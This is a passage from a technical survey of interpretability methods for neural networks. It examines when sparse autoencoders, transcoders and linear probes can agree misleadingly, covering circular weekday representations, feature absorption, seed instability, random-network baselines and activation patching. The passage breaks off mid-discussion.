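For Monday's point, only the Monday latent is active, with a value of 0.2. Since 0.2 × 5 = 1, the SAE reconstructs the point exactly. If an MLP copies its input, a transcoder for that MLP has the same target as the SAE, so the same seven latents predict the MLP's output exactly.

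All three methods appear to show seven separate features, one for each day of the week, but the network may compute with a single angle. To find the day three days after Monday, it could rotate Monday's point by 3/7 of a full turn. The same rotation works for every starting day, whereas a description using seven features would need a separate rule for each.

The agreement is good evidence that the activation indicates which day it is, but not that the days are separate features, because the methods would give the same results if the network used an angle. Training the SAE for longer would not help, since its error is already zero. The SAE could instead describe the points with four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, but two would be active on most days. The average L1 penalty would then be about 1.27, compared with 1 for the seven-latent solution, so training favours the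 seven.

Activations between the days would be more informative. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, both latents would fire weakly, and the reconstruction would point in exactly the right direction with a length of 0.91. This would give a researcher some reason to suspect a continuous angle, although a text that mentioned both days might also activate both latents.

### Circles in language models

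Real language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles using SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar decoder vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined their shape. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the days in order, and other groups gave similar circles for months and for years of the twentieth century. The SAE preserved the circles, but the researchers had to look at groups of latents to see them.

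Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and a feature for dog breeds, with one direction per breed, might split into parts that are never active together. Real features meet the definition only approximately, so they scored how close each group came to meeting it. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

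They also tested whether networks use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly completed 31 and 29 of 49 sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. This shows that the networks use the day's position on the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotating around it.

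Llama 3.1 8B apparently does month arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating a circle of months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The addition happens in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

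The addition depends on the 28 neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found copied in transcoder latents. These neurons work with circles whose periods suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7 or 12. So a researcher could correctly recognise the circle of months and still be wrong about how the network uses it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is continuous. They moved activations around it in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if the network had seven distinct states. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes. Gupta et al. argue that earlier studies interpreted the circle as continuous partly because they steered late in the network.

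Engels and colleagues had also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this kind of shift, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

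If the network treats the days as seven states, the seven latents describe it better than the worked example suggests. But the evidence that it does comes from steering between the days and from checking where activations from ordinary text fall, not from agreement between the three methods. The states are also related, since they are arranged in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity to steering may not reliably indicate a distinct state, and that continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

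### Curves divided into latents

Colours, temperatures, ages and years also form curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on the model's activations to see how they would represent these curves. The SAEs divided each curve among many latents that each covered a small region, often with overlaps, although an SAE could in principle represent a curve with a few latents that span the space it lies in. Some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade.

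A latent for the 1980s could therefore agree with a probe for the 1980s even if the network represents years along a continuous curve. Both detectors would be working correctly, but their agreement would not show that the 1980s are a unit in the network.

Curves can also cause disagreement when no method is wrong. Bhalla and colleagues point out that SAEs can divide the same curve in several equally valid ways, which may be one reason different seeds produce different latents. Comparing decoder vectors, as Engels and colleagues did, was also a poor way to tell which latents belonged to the same curve. Checking which latents tended to fire together, or tended not to, was more reliable.

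### Order stored by size

Linear probes can read both coordinates of a point on a circle, so circles do not contradict the reading claim. But *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception to it. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 entries in the state vector, reproduced at least 95% of sequences exactly.

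These networks store a token's position in the size of its vector. As a simplified example, the sequence A, B, C might become

h = a + 0.1b + 0.01c

where a, b and c are the tokens' vectors. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution, removes that contribution, and can then identify the next token. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, so no direction stands for "the second token is B".

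Csordás and colleagues first tried to change individual tokens by assuming that each position had its own set of directions, but this almost never worked in the two smallest network sizes. Adding a suitably scaled difference between two token vectors worked 83% and 87% of the time. Neither a linear probe nor a nonlinear probe that read every position at once could recover the sequence from the 64-entry state, but a probe that removed one token at a time was almost perfect.

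In these networks, linear methods could wrongly agree that the order of the tokens is not stored. A linear probe for the second token would fail, and an SAE might have a latent for each token but none for its position. The order is stored in how strongly the latents fire, so someone who only checked which ones fired would miss it. Networks with 512 or more entries did use separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models might also store information by magnitude, because they have many features relative to their number of dimensions, but they did not test transformers.

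### Similar structure in different networks

Some of the best recent evidence for the writing claim comes from comparisons between networks. Models trained on different data often place the same items near one another, even when one model handles images and the other text. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the vectors from a variety of models, then compared the models using the latents instead of the vectors. The latents often matched better across models than the vectors did.

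Bangachev and colleagues propose that items have attributes, such as being an animal or being red, and that each model represents these attributes approximately as a sum of directions. Different models can represent the same attributes with different directions. This would explain why the latents match better, since they remove some of what is specific to each model's directions.

But the evidence depends on SAEs, which can also divide other structures into latents. If two networks both placed the days of the week on a circle, their SAEs could each have seven latents, and these would match perfectly. The better match is therefore evidence that the networks share structure that SAEs can describe, but weaker evidence that the networks' own units are directions.

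### What a successful linear probe adds

Linear methods have also worked in practice. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for the hypothesis as overwhelming, because researchers have found many directions that affect what models output. However, steering one concept can also change others. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so steering one will change the others.

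Another defence is that linear probes can fail. Lee and colleagues describe an example from OthelloGPT, a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent were 99% accurate. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, so the activations could contain the information for both. The difference in accuracy is therefore evidence about how the network arranges that information.

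A probe's success is also weaker evidence of a learned direction when probes do nearly as well on an untrained network. In the SAEBench tasks described earlier, probes were 84% accurate on an untrained network, so the same accuracy on the trained one would not be evidence that training had produced a useful direction.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, makes a similar comparison with the raw text. Earlier work used linear probes on Llama 2 to predict where places are and when historical figures died, and took the results as evidence that the model represents space and time. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors such as GloVe, which give each word a single vector computed from the words that tend to occur near it. The vector for a name is the average over its words. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a probe explains,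 on names that were not in its training data.

| Source of the prediction | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, before any processing | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B, best layer on validation data | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Average for the correct country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Llama 2 clearly improves on the word vectors, but mostly by assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and actual latitude was only 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, no probe predicted its coordinates better than guessing their average would have. The probe's success is therefore good evidence that the network has information about countries, but much weaker evidence that it has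 a map.

Some of Llama 2's advantage also comes from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which supply that information, reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama 2 scored about 0.9 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death on the same items.

These comparisons limit what a match between methods can establish. Static word vectors distinguished descriptions of pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. If a latent and a probe both scored 0.88 on those sentences, they might only be detecting word associations that require no processing by the network. The directions in Llama 2 could still be real. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that linear structure can arise from word co-occurrence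 statistics, so a network trained on text could acquire real directions for the same reason. The comparisons also don't apply to steering, which word vectors cannot test.

Examples on which the word vectors do badly make a better test, as with the text-only baselines described earlier. The same static vectors barely separated pain from intense positive experiences (AUROC 0.66 to 0.71), whereas the directions from all 25 language models did separate them.

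## The shared assumption of sparsity

SAEs and transcoders are trained to use few active latents. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning that it can put weight on every entry of the activation, and its training doesn't reward it for using only a few. Pressure towards sparsity can therefore cause the same error in an SAE and a transcoder without affecting a dense probe.

### How sparsity silences a latent

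Absorption, described earlier for the word "short", is an error of this kind. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" with a unit vector s and the word "short" with a perpendicular unit vector t. Ignoring everything else, the activation for "sun" is s and the activation for "short" is s + t. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature reconstructs "short" exactly by activating both latents at strength 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" latent has the decoder vector (s + t)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41.

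To save the penalty, the S latent has to stay silent on "short". The encoder vector s − t achieves this:

(s − t) · s = 1

(s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

The latent now fires on "sun" but not on "short". Its decoder vector is still s, so the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder is only 0.71. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to lower, but it also benefits from merging, which frees one of its k places for something else.

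Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the example. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

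Absorption is easy to overlook because the reconstruction still contains the right information. For "short" in Gemma 2 2B, the absorbing latent had about a fifth of the S latent's cosine similarity with the probe but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. The S latent also looked like a decent detector, with an F1 of 0.81.

Training a transcoder for sparsity creates the same pressure. If an MLP writes one vector for words that start with S and another for "short", the transcoder can activate one fewer latent on "short" by merging the two vectors into one latent. Its S latent may then fail to fire on "short", just as the SAE's does.

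### What a dense probe can expose

Training doesn't reward a probe for failing to fire on "short". In the example, the weight vector s gives a score of 1 on both words, so the probe detects the S that both sparse methods miss. Chanin and colleagues tested their probes on words outside the training set, so the probes couldn't have memorised each word's first letter. None of the public Gemma SAEs they tested had first-letter latents that matched the probes.

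Changing the sparsity didn't close the gap. In SAEs with few active latents, the first-letter latents tended to be right when they fired but to miss many words. With more active latents, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

Not every miss is absorption, so Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if all the main latents for a letter failed to activate, the probe was correct, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the network's spelling. This test probably undercounts absorption, which can also involve several latents or leave the main latent weakly active.

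A dense probe is less useful when sparsity merges independent features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents and use two for each object. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as blue square, and use only one for each object. The arithmetic is the same as for "short", although here neither feature implies the other.

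A probe for blue squares would not reveal the merger. Suppose the directions for blue and square are perpendicular unit vectors, b and q. Along b + q, a blue square scores 2, an object with only one of the two properties scores 1, and everything else scores 0, so a threshold of 1.5 isolates blue squares perfectly. The SAE, the transcoder and the probe could then all seem to confirm a blue-square feature even though the network has no such feature.

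A better test would be to train a probe for blue on squares and circles and then try it on triangles. The probe should still work if the network has one direction for blue, but it should do no better than guessing if the network has nine unrelated directions, one for each combination of color and shape. So a dense probe can reveal that features have been merged only if its labels distinguish those features.

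### Splitting and canonical units

SAEs can also split a general feature into several specific latents. In the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". They detect splitting by allowing a sparse probe one more latent and checking whether its F1 rises by more than 0.03. Splitting is less troubling than absorption, because the two latents together cover the letter and each has a sensible description. But it can make methods appear to disagree when neither has missed anything, for example if an SAE has one latent for the letter and a transcoder has two.

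Splitting and merging both raise the question of whether an SAE's latents are the right units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching", or inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A new latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented.

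In a comparison of GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, the larger SAE had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE had evidently not captured the phrase. The same happened at several larger sizes.

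Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each decoder vector. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

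There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence that latents are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and because it is also a sparse method, it might divide a vector into parts that the network never uses separately. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

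Dictionary size therefore affects what a match between an SAE and a transcoder can establish. Two large dictionaries may both have a blue-square latent because both have enough latents to include one. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes would be a better test of whether colour and shape have been merged, since a small dictionary would be more likely to represent them separately.

### How often an SAE agrees with itself

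It helps to know how well two runs of the same SAE agree before asking how well an SAE agrees with another method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random seed changed. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

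Only 42% of the latents were shared between the SAEs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. As more SAEs were trained, the share of latents with a counterpart rose slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Latents without a counterpart could still be interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description scored 0.865 at predicting when the latent fired, yet the closest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another run, let alone another method, would find the same latent.

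In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

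Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number meant to compensate for how rarely unstable latents fire. Descriptions of unstable latents also referred to superficial patterns more often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of descriptions of stable latents.

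Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions that best summarise the unstable latents in one run also summarise those in other runs well. They explain this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features point in general directions and 20 lie in the same plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane in each run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a few directions can describe points in a plane in many different ways.

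This explanation probably covers only part of the instability, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The shared region in GPT-2 also has far more than two dimensions. By their measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% as many dimensions as the activation has, so finding the same region twice is much less specific than finding the same latent twice.

### Why more data may not help

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while scores on sparse probing with a single latent barely changed. An SAE can therefore do well on a standard test even when almost none of its latents closely match the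 reference's.

They also prove that, as data grow, two such SAEs will converge on the same latents if four conditions hold: both runs have the same objective, their samples represent the same population, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents (identifiability). If several dictionaries are equally good, as in the example of the plane, more data will not make the solution unique. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion training tokens.

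Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, argue that ordinary SAEs are not guaranteed to be identifiable without further assumptions. They instead train on the difference between the activations of two texts, where several unknown concepts may change from one text to the other, but not all. They prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers the concepts that change, up to order and scale.

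One condition is that no two concepts always change together. "Short" and "starts with S" can meet it, because replacing "short" with "sun" changes the word but not the first letter. Another condition is that the changes vary continuously in size, which is harder for a yes-or-no property such as starting with S to meet. The proof addresses the problem of sparsity, but it still assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, as all three methods do.

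### A figure for comparison

Suppose that 35% of an SAE's latents have a match in a transcoder trained on the same MLP. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many latents match when researchers retrain the SAE with a new seed. If 42% do, changing the method made little difference, but if 90% do, it made a large one. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting an SAE's stability across seeds alongside its reconstruction error, and this would also be useful in any comparison between methods.

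If a latent reappears in a quarter of SAE runs, we should expect it to be missing from a transcoder about three quarters of the time, even if the transcoder differs from the SAE no more than another SAE would. Its absence from the transcoder is then very weak evidence that the latent was an error.

However, high stability does not prove correctness. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs. With about 60 active latents, 81% of the L1 SAEs' latents reappeared almost every time, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Absorption also lowers the loss in every run, so it is likely to recur when an SAE is retrained.

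Shared starting values can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this partly explains other researchers' success in matching latents between layers. A comparison between two dictionaries should therefore use different seeds, or the match may come from their shared starting values.

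Matching vectors doesn't ensure that latents do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in networks that process images. Li removed a latent, recorded the change δ in the network's output, then did the same for its match in an SAE with another seed, giving δ′. The error is

Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

where the sums are over images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but half the size, for instance, the pair just passes.

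Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when Li randomly reassigned the matches. Li also kept an SAE's decoder vectors but swapped the encoder vectors among its latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed. Comparing what the two latents add at the edited layer, which doesn't require running the rest of the network, correctly predicted whether a pair passed for at least 98.7% of pairs on the first set of test images.

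### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Another way to find out how often sparse methods could agree on something unreal is to apply them to models that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same average and spread, and in another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

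A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict which highlighted tokens would activate each latent. In many settings, the latents of random networks scored about as well as those of trained networks. The gap was larger in small models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained network a new random vector for each token, even when the token repeated. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

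The control suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. Suppose the input to a network is Dz, where z lists which of many features are present and D contains their directions. If a layer multiplies this by a random matrix W, the result is

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same sparse list z is still present, but written in new directions, so an SAE could recover z even if the network has learned nothing. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random layers with ReLU can also preserve sparse structure, and may increase it.

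The latents of random networks were simpler, however, and tended to fire on one token or a few. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The results show that a good average score for descriptions is not enough to establish that an SAE has found learned features. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that the results do not show that SAEs fail to find such features.

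Gerasimov and colleagues partly addressed the problem by training SAEs on a random version of GPT-2. Few latents reappeared across seeds, although their descriptions could still score well. Reappearance therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, but description scores did not.

The risk of a misleading agreement depends on what counts as a match. An SAE and a transcoder trained on a random network might both have latents that a language model describes as "punctuation", since both receive information about punctuation from the text. These latents would reflect a real property of the activations, but not one the network learned. Requiring the latents' vectors to match would be a stricter test. Researchers could run the same comparison on a trained network and a random one, and use the number of matches in the random one as the baseline.

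### SAEs that miss known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active. Three of the researchers also built the Sparse Transformer described earlier.

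When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains smaller parts of the dictionary to work on their own) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, although all of them explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

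This test is demanding. By the rule mentioned earlier, recovering k active features out of m takes roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, ignoring constant factors. For this test that is 20 × log(160), or about 101 dimensions, and the data have 100. If Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features with 160 active, the same rule would give about 980, well below its 2,304 dimensions, so real activations may be less crowded. But the artificial features were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that the correlations in real networks would make the problem harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. Its average cosine between a true feature and the best latent for it was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active latents, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

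If an SAE and a transcoder both learn common features in preference to rare ones, they will both lack latents for most rare features, so the absence of a rare feature from both would be almost no evidence that the model lacks it. A dense probe with enough labelled examples could still detect the feature. The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms, since it doesn't measure whether two SAEs that miss the true features learn the same wrong directions.

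### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while preventing parts of them from learning. One version kept the decoder vectors at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder vectors. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder vectors move but kept their cosine with their starting values at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The frozen decoder's random vectors followed the spread of real activations.

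| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent (accuracy) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test replaces some of one city's latents with another's. A good edit makes the network output Japan as the country Paris is in, for example, but still output French as the language spoken there. On both this test and sparse probing, at least one version with random parts came close to the fully trained SAE. Descriptions of latents were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen version (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90).

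The result is less dramatic than it seems, because a different version comes close to the trained SAE on each test. Probing uses only how strongly latents fire, which depends on the encoder. The version with a frozen decoder still had a trainable encoder, so its accuracy of 0.69 is not very surprising. With a frozen encoder, accuracy fell to 0.64, which keeps about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

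Editing depends heavily on the decoder, and the version with a frozen decoder scored only 0.55. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, a version that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 and the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527, so the test could hardly have separated good SAEs from useless ones in that setting.

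The soft-frozen version is harder to dismiss, but its vectors are not random either. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a vector has practically no chance of pointing along any given feature, but many vectors with learned components could still represent a feature together. When the researchers raised the required cosine to 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

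Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. The tests can detect learning, but a good score is weak evidence that a particular latent is a unit of the network.

The same weakness affects agreement when researchers use labels to match latents. A dictionary with 73,728 random encoder vectors will contain some that separate positive from negative reviews fairly well, including new reviews. Two such dictionaries could each supply a "sentiment latent", and these would tend to agree with each other and with a probe. Both latents would carry real information about sentiment, but neither would be a feature that an SAE had discovered.

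Comparing effects makes this kind of agreement much less likely. Li matched latents from trained SAEs with latents from SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed the test for similar effects. Li tested only SAEs, and only on image networks. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, but they note that the same method of freezing parts would apply to them. Researchers could freeze a transcoder's decoder, count how many SAE latents it still appears to match, and use the count to estimate how many of the original matches required learned directions.

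## Evidence that does not rest on the same assumptions

Probes, SAEs and transcoders all learn from recorded activations, so another method that uses the same activations may make the same errors. Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by changing the activations, dropping the assumption of linearity, or predicting what the network will do with new inputs. They can also check how often the methods agree on an untrained network.

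### Ablation, patching and steering

Several studies described earlier used ablation, which removes part of an activation, or steering, which adds a vector to it. Activation patching instead copies in part of the activation from a run on another text. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers could save the activation at one layer from that run and copy it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now completes this text with "Paris", the copied activation contained information that the model uses to produce the completion.

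Interventions can therefore expose cases where a latent and a probe both detect something the network represents but doesn't use. They don't rule out every confound. If the model itself classified text as AI-written based on full stops, patching a full-stop latent would change the classification, even though the latent doesn't represent AI authorship in general.

A failed ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about statistical testing, gives an example in which two components each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Ablating one component never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. But if the input is 0 and researchers patch a 1 into either component, the output becomes 1.

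To patch a single direction, researchers use a unit vector v:

h_new = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the activation from the other text. This kind of patch changes h only along v, so it still relies on the assumption that the concept is a direction. Copying all of h′ avoids that assumption but also changes every other concept.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

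*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses patching to compare how well different methods isolate a variable that a model might compute. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a method has found where a model stores the carried one, copying that part of the model's activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of patches that produce the predicted answer.

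The researchers tested SAE latents, principal components and single entries of the activation, which they call neurons, training a mask in each case to choose which units to copy. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). DAS uses gradient descent to find directions that produce the predicted answers when patched, rather than choosing from a fixed list of units. The table gives average scores over layers for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets.

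| What the patch copies | Position of the correct answer | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Activation entries | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

SAE latents did no better than activation entries, which fits their weak steering scores in AxBench. DAS did best, but it was the only method that learned its directions from the predicted answers.

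In the test about cities, half of the prompts ask about a different attribute, such as the language, which the patch should not change. A patch that did nothing would therefore score about 50. The SAE latents' average of 64 is evidence that they carry information about continents that the model uses, though they isolate it imperfectly. If a DAS direction and a set of latents both pass this test, the model's answers support both. But the mask and the DAS direction are trained on the same pairs of prompts, so a flaw in those prompts could still distort both.

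All the methods did poorly on the carried one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may represent it non-linearly. The methods' shared failure is consistent with both explanations, because every method for isolating the variable searches for it along directions.

### Patches that use a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce the right answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units and its output are

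h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The third unit passes x to the output. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

Suppose a researcher patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The projection onto v also determines x exactly, because v · h = x/√2. A probe along v, a latent along v and the patch would appear to confirm one another, even though the network does not normally use this direction to pass on x.

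Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, the model correctly adds "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers still used DAS to search that MLP's neurons for the order of the names. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, so a value above 100% means that the model came to prefer the other name on average.

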